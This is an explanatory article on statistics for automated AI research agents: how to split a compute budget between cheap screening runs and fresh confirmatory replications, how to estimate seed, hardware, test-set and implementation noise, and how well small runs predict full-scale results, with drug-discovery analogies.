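# Dividing research compute between cheap screening runs and confirmatory replication

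## Why an apparent win needs a second test

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes machine-learning ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and reads the results by itself. Someone who operates hundreds of them soon has more ideas than computing power to test them properly, and must decide how to divide a fixed number of runs. Testing each idea once covers the most ideas but leaves every result in doubt, while testing each one ten times gives more reliable results for only a tenth as many ideas. Drug companies, which search large libraries of chemical compounds for the few that act on a disease, long ago settled on a two-stage compromise. Each candidate gets one cheap *screening run*. Those whose results clear a *threshold* are called *apparent wins*, and only they get a set of fresh *confirmatory runs* to determine whether the gain is real.

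Replication uses compute that could have tested new ideas. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a single run gives a misleading result.

### What one run measures

*autoresearch*, a program that Andrej Karpathy published in 2026, is a compact example of an automated researcher. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), the agent starts from a program description and a metric, changes the code, trains for at most five minutes, and keeps the change only if the metric improves. Each new change builds on the last accepted code, so a change accepted by mistake becomes part of the base for everything after it.

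Two runs of identical code rarely give the same score. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and a number called the *seed* fixes these choices. Changing the seed moves the final score a little, even though the idea being tested is the same. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) compares this movement to a noise floor, the level a signal must exceed to be detected. The usual measure of this *noise* is its standard deviation. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of runs land within one standard deviation of the average.

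The seed can even determine whether a method appears to help or hurt. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods for self-improvement in AI models, reports that one method based on majority voting raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the first seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points on the next two, so anyone who stopped after the first run would have recorded a win. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents trained by reinforcement learning. For gains of the size that papers usually publish, the sign of a single-run result is close to a coin flip.

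Results vary with how an idea is implemented as well as with the seed. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write many separate programs from the same written specification. The programs' accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tested the keep-if-better rule on a change that could not affect the result. They trained a small language model, scored in bits per byte (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), and then submitted a version with only a variable renamed. When the check compared one run of the new code with one fresh run of the old, it accepted the renamed variable 8 times in 20, where theory predicts half. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that studies produced by agents often use single seeds and lack variance estimates.

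### A running example

Requiring a minimum margin of improvement reduces the number of these accidental wins. The calculations of how much it reduces them all use the same set of assumptions.

The budget is 10,000 runs, each using the same amount of compute. Of the automated researchers' ideas, 5% are real improvements that each raise the metric by exactly one standard deviation of single-run noise, and the other 95% have no effect. Results are normally distributed, and the operator knows the baseline's average precisely from repeated runs. Screening uses one run per idea. Confirmation uses ten fresh runs, and an idea passes if their average reaches a threshold that a useless idea would reach only 1% of the time. Averaging ten runs divides the noise by √10, to 0.32 standard deviations, so the threshold is 2.33 × 0.32 = 0.74 standard deviations above the baseline. A real improvement, whose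 average centres on 1, passes about 80% of the time.

The *base rate* is the share of proposals that are real improvements, here 5%. Measured base rates are scarce. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instructions they would have replaced, depending on the model and the task. These results are only a loose guide to training recipes, but they suggest that 5% is cautious and plausible. Most of the later rewrites did harm, and a harmful idea passes a screen less often than one that does nothing, so in that respect the example is somewhat too pessimistic.

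If the screening threshold is 1.5 standard deviations, a useless idea passes 6.7% of the time, which is the *false positive rate*. A real idea with an average result of 1 standard deviation needs only another half a standard deviation of luck, so it passes 31% of the time, which is the *power* of the screen. Both rates apply to ideas already known to be useless or real. The operator knows only that an idea passed, and so needs the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of passing ideas that are useless.

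If all 10,000 runs go on screening, 500 real ideas and 9,500 useless ones enter. About 154 real ones pass (31% of 500) and about 635 useless ones (6.7% of 9,500). Of the 789 apparent wins, then, 80% are false, or four in five. In general, with base rate b, false positive rate α and power p,

false discovery rate = (1 − b)α / [(1 − b)α + bp].

An idea that passes the screen is 20% likely to be real, because useless ideas outnumber real ones nineteen to one before the screen begins. People often conclude from the 6.7% that the likelihood is 93%, but 6.7% is the share of useless ideas that pass. If the share of real ideas were 39%, the top of Hu and Tang's range, the same screen would have a false discovery rate of about 25%.

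The 6.7% false positive rate also depends on a well-measured baseline. If the operator compares one run of the new code with one run of the old, both results are noisy, so the standard deviation of the difference grows by a factor of √2 and the false positive rate at the same threshold rises to 14%.

Even with a stricter threshold, most of the accepted ideas can be useless. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of cooperating research agents, accepts an improvement outright if it exceeds two standard deviations of the noise, and requires a second seed only for smaller improvements. Under the example's assumptions, 79 real ideas and 216 useless ones would be accepted outright, a false discovery rate of 73%.

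### The winner's curse

Results chosen for being high tend to overstate the true effect. This is known as the *winner's curse*, and it exaggerates the gains from useless ideas the most. The operator therefore can't separate real gains from lucky ones just by their size.

The size of the inflation follows from the truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with everything below the threshold cut away. Write φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) for the area to its left. The area to the right of z is 1 − Φ(z), the probability of passing. To average the results in that right-hand tail, sum x·φ(x) from z upwards and divide by the area. The sum has a simple value: the slope of φ at x is −x·φ(x), so adding up x·φ(x) from z to infinity gives φ(z). The average of the tail is therefore φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)). For an idea with true gain μ, noise s and threshold t, shifting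 and rescaling gives

average measured gain of those that pass = μ + s·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), with z = (t − μ)/s.

Zanolini and Le prove this formula for their own setting, where the baseline is also noisy. In the running example, s is 1 and t is 1.5.

For a useless idea, μ is 0 and z is 1.5. The curve's height at z is 0.130 and the area to the right is 0.067, so useless ideas that pass show an average gain of 0.130/0.067 = 1.94. For a real idea, μ is 1 and z is 0.5. The height is 0.352 and the area is 0.309, so the luck term is 0.352/0.309 = 1.14 and real ideas that pass show an average gain of 1 + 1.14 = 2.14.

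Before selection, the average scores of real and useless ideas differed by one standard deviation. Among the apparent wins they differ by only 0.2, while the scores within each group spread by about 0.4 to 0.5, so the screening score barely separates the two groups. Luck more than doubles the average measured gain of the real ideas that pass, and it accounts for all of the gain of the useless ones. Raising the threshold narrows the gap further. At 2.33, which only 1% of useless ideas pass, real ideas average 2.79 and useless ones 2.67.

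A very high score is some evidence that an idea is real. A score of x multiplies the odds that the idea is real by e^(x − 0.5), and those odds start at 1 to 19. A score of 2 raises the probability to 19%, and a score of 3 raises it to 39%. An idea is more likely real than not only if it scores above 3.44, and about six in 10,000 ideas would score that high.

Picking the top scorer from a batch has the same effect as applying a threshold. Hu and Tang use the standard result that the best of 16 draws of pure noise averages 1.77 standard deviations above zero, so sixteen useless ideas with one run each will usually produce an apparent win. They also calculate that if ideas are accepted whenever they measure above zero, one that lowers the true score by one standard deviation will get through about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement overstates the truth by an average of 1.53 standard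 deviations, so the log shows a gain of about half a standard deviation for a harmful change.

These distortions are large. In a stream of submissions that Zanolini and Le simulated, the runs used to decide acceptance showed 6.974 bits per byte of progress, more than twice the 3.194 that had really occurred. Hu and Tang's loops judged every rewrite on the same questions. The final selection score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the loops reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they reused 256.

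A program can also win because it happened to be written well, even if the idea behind it adds little. When Ning and colleagues kept the program with the best development score, it gained on average 0.48 or 0.80 accuracy points over the baseline on separate data, depending on how freely the agent could work. Fresh programs written for the same ideas gained 0.10 and 0.35 points in the same two settings. Unlike a gain from a lucky seed, the selected programs' advantage held on new data, so they were somewhat better programs, but their ideas deserved less credit than the scores suggested. Most of the difference between selected and fresh programs came from a few tasks, and on the median task it was only about 0.03 points.

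### Spending the whole budget in one stage

The operator could still use a single strict stage instead of two. The two extreme ways to do this both have a 1% false positive rate.

In the wide design, each of the 10,000 ideas gets one run and must score at least 2.33 to be accepted. This strict threshold cuts the power to 9%, so the operator accepts about 46 of the 500 real ideas, along with 95 useless ones. In the deep design, each idea gets ten runs, which raises the power to 80%, but the budget then covers only 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are real. The operator accepts about 40 of those and about 10 useless ones. The table compares both designs with the loose screen above.

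| Design, 10,000 runs in all | Ideas tested | Real ideas accepted | Useless ideas accepted | False discovery rate | Average measured gain, real / useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, threshold 1.5 | 10,000 | 154 | 635 | 80% | 2.14 / 1.94 |
| One run each, threshold 2.33 | 10,000 | 46 | 95 | 67% | 2.79 / 2.67 |
| Ten runs each, threshold 0.74 | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 19% | 1.11 / 0.84 |

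The last two rows find nearly the same number of real improvements, but the deep design produces far fewer false positives. It also measures gains more accurately. For real ideas that pass, the measured gain overstates the true effect by 11%, compared with 179% in the wide design. However, the deep design uses 9,500 of its 10,000 runs to test useless ideas ten times each, when one run would have been enough to drop most of them. The wide design runs each idea only once, and it misses 454 real ones because a single run is often not enough to meet so strict a standard.

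Testing in two stages finds more real ideas and accepts fewer false ones than either extreme, using the same 10,000 runs. A loose screen uses one run per idea and drops 93% of the useless ones, so only about 8% of all ideas go on to the ten-run test. The size of the improvement depends on the threshold.

The second test has to consist of new runs, because reanalyzing the screening result cannot remove the luck that selected it. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, trace the principle to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who held in 1935 that one significant experiment is never enough to establish a phenomenon. They also show how little reanalysis can establish by giving two AI agents the same American health survey and opposite instructions. One agent found a link between vitamin D and depression (p = 0.0006), while the other, with equally defensible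 analytical choices, found none (p = 0.855). Some machine-learning contests already require repeats. In one described in *Prime Agent* (2026), the goal is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and a record must be an average over eight seeds.

Hu and Tang, however, tested a select-then-confirm rule in their loops, and over whole runs it did not beat keeping whatever scored higher. Their rule split one fixed set of questions in two, chose the best rewrite on one half and checked it on the other, which left less data for screening. The loop also reused the same halves in every generation, so later checks were not independent of earlier choices. Both features probably weakened the rule, though the experiment does not isolate the effect of either. A programme that confirms on new seeds avoids the second problem, but every confirmatory run still uses compute that could have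 gone to new ideas.

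## Measuring the noise before spending the budget

The running example measures every gain in units of single-run noise, which assumes the operator already knows how large that noise is. In practice, the operator has to estimate it by running the unchanged baseline several times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. This step is easy to skip. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes further training of an existing language model, at first compared recipes as if a second run of the same recipe would return the same score. Varying the seed later moved the scores by roughly twice the ±3.4 points usually quoted for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

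The same idea can score differently depending on the seed, the hardware, the choice of test questions, and the program that implements it. Separating sources of variation predates automated research. Ning and colleagues cite *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), as an earlier example. Each source needs its own kind of repeat, so an operator who repeats only one kind will underestimate the total variation.

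### The seed

For language models, the noise in the final loss (the error in predicting text, where lower is better) is small in absolute terms. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, with five runs per setting. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the two sources contributed independently, their squares would add and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. Instead, either source alone produced nearly the full 0.0082. A small early difference seems to be enough to make training end slightly differently, so fixing one source makes runs only a little more repeatable.

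These figures don't carry over to other models. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0033 across five sets of starting weights for a 5.5-million-parameter model, less than half as much. The study's headline result had come from the worst of the five runs. Noise also differs between metrics. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on standard language-understanding tasks and found that scores on some tasks barely changed across five seeds, while scores on many others changed a lot. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* therefore measures the noise separately for each problem and credits a gain only if it exceeds that noise by a fixed margin on fresh seeds.

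The measured standard deviation is uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, five baseline runs give a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Twenty runs narrow it to between 0.76 and 1.46 times. Twenty runs use 0.2% of the budget in the running example, a small share for an estimate that every later calculation uses.

When there isn't enough compute for even a few full repeats, the spread between the final checkpoints of a single run can stand in for the spread between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model ten times with different starting weights and ten times with different data orders, then compared the two kinds of spread. They correlated closely across benchmarks (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The checkpoint spread can therefore indicate which benchmarks are noisier, but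 the correlation doesn't show that the two spreads are equal, so the operator still needs some real repeats to estimate the size of the spread between runs.

### The hardware

Two runs with the same code and seed can still differ on a graphics processor. The processor can add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the total slightly because every addition is rounded. The AI company Prime Intellect, which ran agents on the small-model training contest mentioned earlier, reports in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that this hardware noise is much smaller than the noise from changing the seed. The operator can measure the hardware noise by repeating one seed several times.

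On ordinary processors, the noise can disappear. When Ning and colleagues reran 80 of their programs, each one got exactly as many test items right as before. But busy hardware caused a different problem in their study. On one large task, 55 runs hit the time limit, and 29 of them finished when fewer jobs ran at once. When screening runs have a time limit, a good idea can fail because the machine was crowded.

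### The test questions

A test set is a sample of all the questions the operator could have asked, and a different sample would give a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about √(p(1 − p)/N). HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If two such models were tested on separate samples of this size, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level.

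Running more seeds doesn't reveal data noise, because every run answers the same questions. Wang separates it from *prediction noise*, the variation between repeated answers to one question:

total variance = variance across questions of the expected score + average variance of repeated answers to the same question.

Averaging over repeats shrinks only the second term. Comparing two models question by question shrinks the first, because both are tested on the same easy and hard questions. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, either step alone lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to about 8, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

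Data noise matters to an operator who wants a model that does better on new questions, but not to one who cares only about a fixed set, such as a list of open problems. Confirmatory runs on the old test set can show that a gain survives a change of seed, but not that it extends to new questions. When Hu and Tang's loops reused 16 questions, the gains held only on those questions.

### How many runs a gain needs

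Once the operator knows the noise s, the number of runs needed to detect a gain δ follows in two steps. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of s/√n. To keep the false positive rate at α, the threshold must sit z_α standard deviations above a well-measured baseline, at z_α·s/√n, where z_α is the point on the bell curve with area α to its right. For a real improvement to pass with the desired power, its true gain must lie a further z_p standard deviations above the threshold, where z_p is the point with an area equal to the power to its left. So δ = (z_α + z_p)·s/√n, and solving for n gives

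n = [(z_α + z_p)·s/δ]².

For a 1% false positive rate and 80% power, z_α is 2.33 and z_p is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 10, which gives the ten confirmatory runs in the running example. If the baseline is not already well measured, both averages are noisy, so each recipe needs twice as many runs.

| True gain, in multiples of the noise | Same gain in loss, if the noise is 0.0082 | Runs of the new recipe, baseline known | Runs of each recipe, baseline not known |
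|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 161 | 321 |
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 1,004 | 2,007 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs, so a programme that looks for gains a tenth the size of the noise won't have enough compute to confirm many of them. Halving the noise cuts the number of runs to a quarter. The formula treats s as known, so an operator who estimates it from only a few runs needs somewhat more runs than the table gives.

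### Comparing two recipes on the same seed

One way to cut the noise is to run the old and new recipes on the same seed and subtract. Write σ₁ and σ₀ for the noise of the two recipes and ρ for the correlation between their scores across seeds. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so a single pair has variance

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀,

which becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ) when both recipes have noise σ. With independent seeds the covariance is zero and the variance is 2σ². Sharing the seed therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. A seed that is lucky for one recipe tends to be lucky for the other, and the shared luck cancels. *FlowCred* (2026) contains a short proof for the average over several seeds, where the whole expression is divided by the number of seeds.

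Pairing seeds can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained simulated governments with and without a basic-income policy on 22 shared seeds. The correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. At a correlation of 0.9, the 44 paired runs are as informative as 440 independent ones. In one setting, the estimated effect on wealth inequality was −0.039, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma treated the runs as independent, the interval widened to between −0.097 and 0.018, which would have left even the direction of the effect uncertain. The correlations were probably so high because each seed steered both versions toward the same kind of tax policy.

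A shared seed may help less in neural network training, because it only helps if the change being tested leaves most of the training path intact, and many changes don't. An extra layer can change the order in which random numbers are used, so every later weight starts from a different value even with the same seed. A new batch size changes which examples are grouped together. Figures from *Pre-training under infinite compute* suggest how much correlation might remain after such changes. Fixing the data order lowered the variance by about 14%, which implies a correlation of about 0.14 between two runs that share only their data order. The same calculation gives 0.23 for runs that share only their starting weights. These values are very rough because they come from five runs per setting, but at correlations that low, a shared seed cancels little of the noise.

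Pairing can add noise. If the operator already knows the baseline's average, comparing a single unpaired run against it has variance σ², while the paired difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller only if ρ exceeds 0.5. An operator who has measured ρ can avoid the added noise by subtracting only a fraction ρ of the baseline's deviation from its average on that seed, which gives a variance of σ²(1 − ρ²), never more than σ². If ρ is negative, as Sharma notes, plain pairing does worse than independent seeds.

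Two recipes' scores can also correlate well across seeds on one metric and badly on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares ordinary language-model training with training that starts on artificial symbol sequences, using three shared seeds. Averaged over the downstream tasks, the baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains within each seed were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the gain ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

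The operator should therefore measure the correlation by running the baseline and a few typical changes on perhaps ten shared seeds. Rerunning identical code on one seed measures only the hardware noise, which is the lower limit of what pairing can reach. Baseline runs can be reused in many comparisons, so pairing doesn't have to double the compute used for screening. But if every idea is compared with the same baseline run and the correlation is weak, an unlucky baseline makes all the ideas look good.

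### The Implementation Lottery

The program written to implement an idea also adds noise, and *The Implementation Lottery*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Ning and colleagues, measures how much.

The researchers wrote each idea on a card that fixed the essential mechanism and left other choices open. For example, one card required the program to add products of pairs of input columns, but not a particular way to generate or rescale them. AI agents then made 3,048 separate attempts to implement these cards on 31 tasks that involved classifying the rows of a table. Some agents had at most four model calls per program, while others could read and edit files over many turns. In the final round, which covered 18 tasks, the researchers used five programs per idea to choose among ideas and twelve new programs per idea as an independent reference. They used different parts of the data for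 selection and final scoring.

Three programs written from the column-products card changed accuracy by +2.16, +0.43 and −1.73 points, so the card could have been logged as a success or a failure depending on which program was run. The card left the learner's settings open, which widened the spread. In the final round, where most cards fixed those settings, programs for the same idea still had a standard deviation of 1.17 points for the limited agents and 0.98 for the freer ones. Changing the seed of a finished program moved accuracy by only about 0.46 and 0.45 points, respectively. By the study's estimate, small test sets account for about 22% and 32% of the variance between programs. The rest appears to reflect real differences, since programs that beat others for the same idea on one slice of data tended to do so on the other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.68).

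The main hypothesis tests compared choosing an idea by averaging several programs per idea with choosing by one program or by the best of three. None of the differences was significant, with all four p-values at least 0.56 after correction for multiple testing. This is weak evidence that averaging is useless, because the two rules in each comparison tied on 8 to 11 of the 18 tasks, which left few tasks to tell them apart. The confidence intervals still allow a benefit of about 0.3 points from averaging five programs instead of using one.

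The advantage of selected programs over fresh ones, described earlier, comes from a secondary comparison, also planned in advance. It was 0.38 points among the limited agents (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 among the freer ones (0.05 to 1.12). One task supplied 51% of the total for the limited agents, and another supplied 71% for the freer ones. Without those tasks, the averages fall to 0.20 and 0.14. Among programs that a language model judged faithful to their card, the advantage among the freer agents falls from 0.33 to 0.01 when one task is removed. The study also used only one family of language models, four kinds of idea and small classifiers. It is good evidence that implementation noise exists and can exceed seed noise, but its one-point figure is weak evidence about the size of that noise in language-model training.

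### More seeds or more programs

If an operator wants to know how good an idea is on average, runs can go to more seeds of one program or to more programs. Let σ_M be the noise between programs and σ_R the noise between seeds. With J programs and K seeds for each, Ning and colleagues use the standard formula

variance of the idea's average = σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK).

More seeds reduce only the second term. For the limited agents, σ_M² is 1.367 and σ_R² is 0.211, in squared accuracy points. Running one program on one seed gives a standard deviation of 1.26 points. Running that program on ten seeds lowers it to 1.18, while running ten programs on one seed each lowers it to 0.40.

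Programs also cost something to write. If each program costs c_M and each seed costs c_R, a budget B pays for J = B/(c_M + K·c_R) programs. Substituting this into the formula gives a variance of

(σ_M² + σ_R²/K)(c_M + K·c_R)/B.

Multiplied out, only two terms depend on K: σ_M²·c_R·K, which grows with more seeds, and σ_R²·c_M/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of seeds per program is

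K* = (σ_R/σ_M)·√(c_M/c_R).

K has to be a whole number, so the practical question is when a second seed is worth running. Going from one seed to two adds σ_M²·c_R and saves σ_R²·c_M/2, so it helps only if c_M/c_R exceeds 2σ_M²/σ_R². For the limited agents, this threshold is 13.0, but writing and checking a program took about 35 seconds and running a seed about 14, a ratio of only 2.6. For the freer agents, the threshold is 9.5 and the ratio is 3.7, so one seed per program is better in both cases. In the time spent on twelve programs with three seeds each, the limited agents could have tested 18 programs on one seed each, with 27% lower variance.

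The averages hide large differences between ideas. For cards about when to stop training, the study detected no variation between programs but a good deal between seeds, so repeating seeds is the right choice. For one type of classifier, every program scored the same on all three seeds, so extra seeds would have added no measured precision. In language-model training, a run usually costs far more than writing its code, so c_M/c_R is close to zero. Under the rule, almost every run should then use a new program, unless programs for the same idea barely differ. The rule applies only when the operator wants to judge the idea. Someone who plans to keep the winning code can count its quality as part of the gain and vary only the seed, though a fresh implementation can still serve as confirmation when others will build on the idea.

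### When the noise estimate is wrong

Suppose the operator in the running example believes the noise is 1 when it is really 1.5. The screening threshold stays at 1.5, but 15.9% of useless ideas now pass it instead of 6.7%. Screening 10,000 ideas produces about 1,690 apparent wins instead of 789, so confirming them all with ten runs each would take 16,900 runs instead of 7,900. The final test's false positive rate also rises from 1% to 6%, and the false discovery rate among confirmed ideas rises from 5% to 41%.

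The operator has about a 22% chance of underestimating the noise by at least this much with five baseline runs, and about a 2% chance with twenty. Leaving out a source of noise can cause a larger error than using too few runs. In Ning and colleagues' study, rerunning one finished program with new seeds would have given a noise estimate of 0.46 points, but results from fresh programs for the same idea varied by 1.26 points, almost three times as much.

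Overestimating the noise does harm that is harder to notice, because discarded ideas produce no failed confirmations. If the noise is really 0.67, a threshold of 1.5 passes only 113 of the 500 real ideas. With the right estimate, the operator could have lowered the threshold to 1.0, passed the same 6.7% of useless ideas and kept 250 real ones. Confirmation would also have needed four or five runs per idea instead of ten. Some agents in the Prime Intellect runs measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the figure in their instructions, which was slightly too large.

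## Choosing a cheap run that predicts the expensive one

Repeated runs can show that an idea improves the screening run, but not that it improves the model the operator eventually wants to train. Screening runs save compute by using a smaller model or stopping sooner, and an idea that helps under those conditions may do nothing or even do harm at full scale. Averaging over more seeds doesn't correct for this difference in scale, because every repeat shares it.

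### Predictive validity

*Predictive validity* is the correlation, across ideas, between the result of the cheap run and the outcome that matters, which here is an idea's average gain at full scale. A correlation of 1 means the cheap run ranks ideas perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

Noise lowers the correlation, and so does the mismatch between the two scales. Suppose that ideas' true gains in the small run have variance v and correlate with their full-scale gains at r. The operator averages n small runs, each with noise s. The noise has nothing to do with the full-scale gain, so it leaves the covariance alone, but it raises the variance of the measured score from v to v + s²/n. Therefore

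predictive validity = r·√(v/(v + s²/n)).

If r is 0.6 and ideas differ about as much as repeated runs do (v = s²), predictive validity is 0.42 with one run and 0.57 with ten, and adding more runs can't raise it above 0.6.

To see what a given correlation is worth, measure scores and full-scale gains in standard deviations across ideas, and assume that together they follow a two-variable normal distribution with correlation ρ. An idea with a screening score of y then has an expected full-scale gain of ρy, relative to the average idea. If the operator screens N ideas and takes the top scorer, its expected score is m_N, the average maximum of N draws from a bell curve, so

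expected full-scale gain of the top idea = ρ·m_N.

The maximum grows slowly with N, while the gain grows in direct proportion to ρ.

| Predictive validity | 10 ideas (m = 1.54) | 100 ideas (m = 2.51) | 1,000 ideas (m = 3.24) | 10,000 ideas (m = 3.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
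| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 |

Suppose an operator can afford either 10,000 cheap runs with a predictive validity (correlation) of 0.4, or 1,000 runs that cost ten times as much and have a predictive validity of 0.5. The top idea found is worth 1.54 standard deviations on average with the cheap runs and 1.62 with the expensive ones, so the small rise in correlation helps more than screening ten times as many ideas. At a correlation of 0.4, the operator would have to screen about 23,000 ideas to match the expensive runs.

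The expensive screen loses its advantage when the screen is small. With 100 cheap runs or 10 expensive ones, the cheap runs win by 1.00 to 0.77, because the best score rises quickly with the number of runs when there are few of them. The expensive screen also loses its advantage when the operator wants many winners. The best 100 of 10,000 ideas have an average score of 2.67, compared with 1.75 for the best 100 of 1,000. At full scale, the cheap screen's winners therefore average 1.07 and the expensive screen's average 0.88.

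The model assumes that ideas' values follow a bell curve, but in the running example 95% of ideas do nothing and the rest all help equally. Because so few ideas differ from the others, a single run in that example has a predictive validity of only 0.21, even with no mismatch between scales.

### Cheaper screening and costlier drugs

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used this kind of model to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools became far more efficient. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes compounds in bulk, let a chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Automated screening cut the cost of testing compounds against a protein tenfold from the mid-1990s.

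In their model, each candidate drug has a score on a cheap test and a true value, such as success with regulators. A candidate passes if its score exceeds one threshold and is good if its true value exceeds another. They treat a stricter passing threshold as a larger screening volume, since passing only the top thousandth means screening about a thousand candidates for each one that passes. They then calculate the share of passing candidates that are good, which is one minus the false discovery rate.

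Over much of the range examined, adding 0.1 to the correlation between a test and the outcome it predicts increased the share of good candidates among those accepted more than screening ten times as many did. In some cases, it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. Suppose 1% of candidates are good and the test has a correlation of 0.4. If a company accepts the top thousandth, about 14% of them are good. Screening ten times as many candidates and accepting only the top ten-thousandth raises the share to about 21%. Keeping the original cutoff but using a test with a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 23% without any extra screening. At very low correlations, screening more candidates adds almost nothing.

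Adding another test can lower the share of good candidates if it correlates strongly with the existing test but weakly with the true outcome. For the same reason, agreement between two small training runs isn't evidence that either predicts the full-scale one.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that costs rose because the animal and laboratory models that best predicted human results had already led to effective drugs, so companies had less reason to look for more drugs for the same diseases. Research moved to diseases that had only poor models. They also suspect that the industry too heavily favored fast tests against single molecular targets, which often predicted patients' outcomes badly.

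A follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, adds historical cases. Around 1930, researchers found more useful drugs by testing a few hundred antibacterial compounds in living animals than companies found around 2000 with target-based screens of about ten million. Drugs that act directly on hepatitis C became practical only after researchers found a way to copy the virus's genetic material reliably in cell cultures. The follow-up estimates that small improvements in the predictive validity of all the work before human trials could be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate. In *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell and Singh (2025) apply the argument to AI drug discovery, where they say some early companies mostly automated the use of tests that didn't predict human results.

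The arithmetic is better supported than the historical claim that the correlation fell over time. That claim remains a hypothesis, because drug companies rarely try rejected candidates in people and so can't measure the correlation directly. Other causes probably contributed too. Scannell and Singh themselves describe stricter ethical and regulatory demands, which made early human trials slower and more expensive. Another common explanation is that companies found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this risks being circular, because people often judge how easy the drugs were by how productive research was at the time.

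The calculation alone also doesn't justify the advice to prefer quality over volume, because it gives the benefit of a 0.1 rise in correlation but not the money or time needed to achieve it. A better disease model may take decades to invent, whereas an operator training AI models can always buy a larger or longer screening run.

### How well small runs choose training data

AI researchers can also test rejected candidates at full scale, which drug companies mostly can't do. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for training data in *DataDecide*. They trained language models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), and tested them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters. The share of pairs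 for which it did, which they call *decision accuracy*, was about 80% for models with 150 million parameters, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the two-variable normal model, decision accuracy equals ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so 80% accuracy corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.81. A run at 150 million parameters uses about 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word pieces), and every model in the study was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size.

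A typical research programme is unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.81, because the collections differed greatly from one another, while automated researchers often propose small changes to one recipe. If the ideas' full-scale gains were only half as spread out and the mismatch stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.57 and decision accuracy to 69%.

A smaller study of fine-tuning data, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), gives a similar figure for larger models. It ranks seven recipes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and again on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the two rankings agree on 17 of the 21 pairs, or 81%. The recipe that came third on the smaller model fell to fifth on the larger one.

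Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling-law extrapolation, which involves training at several small sizes and extending the trend to larger ones. None led to better choices than training at a single small size with the same compute. The trends they observed crossed often, which a ranking at one size can't predict, but the fitted curves evidently didn't predict the crossings well enough to help.

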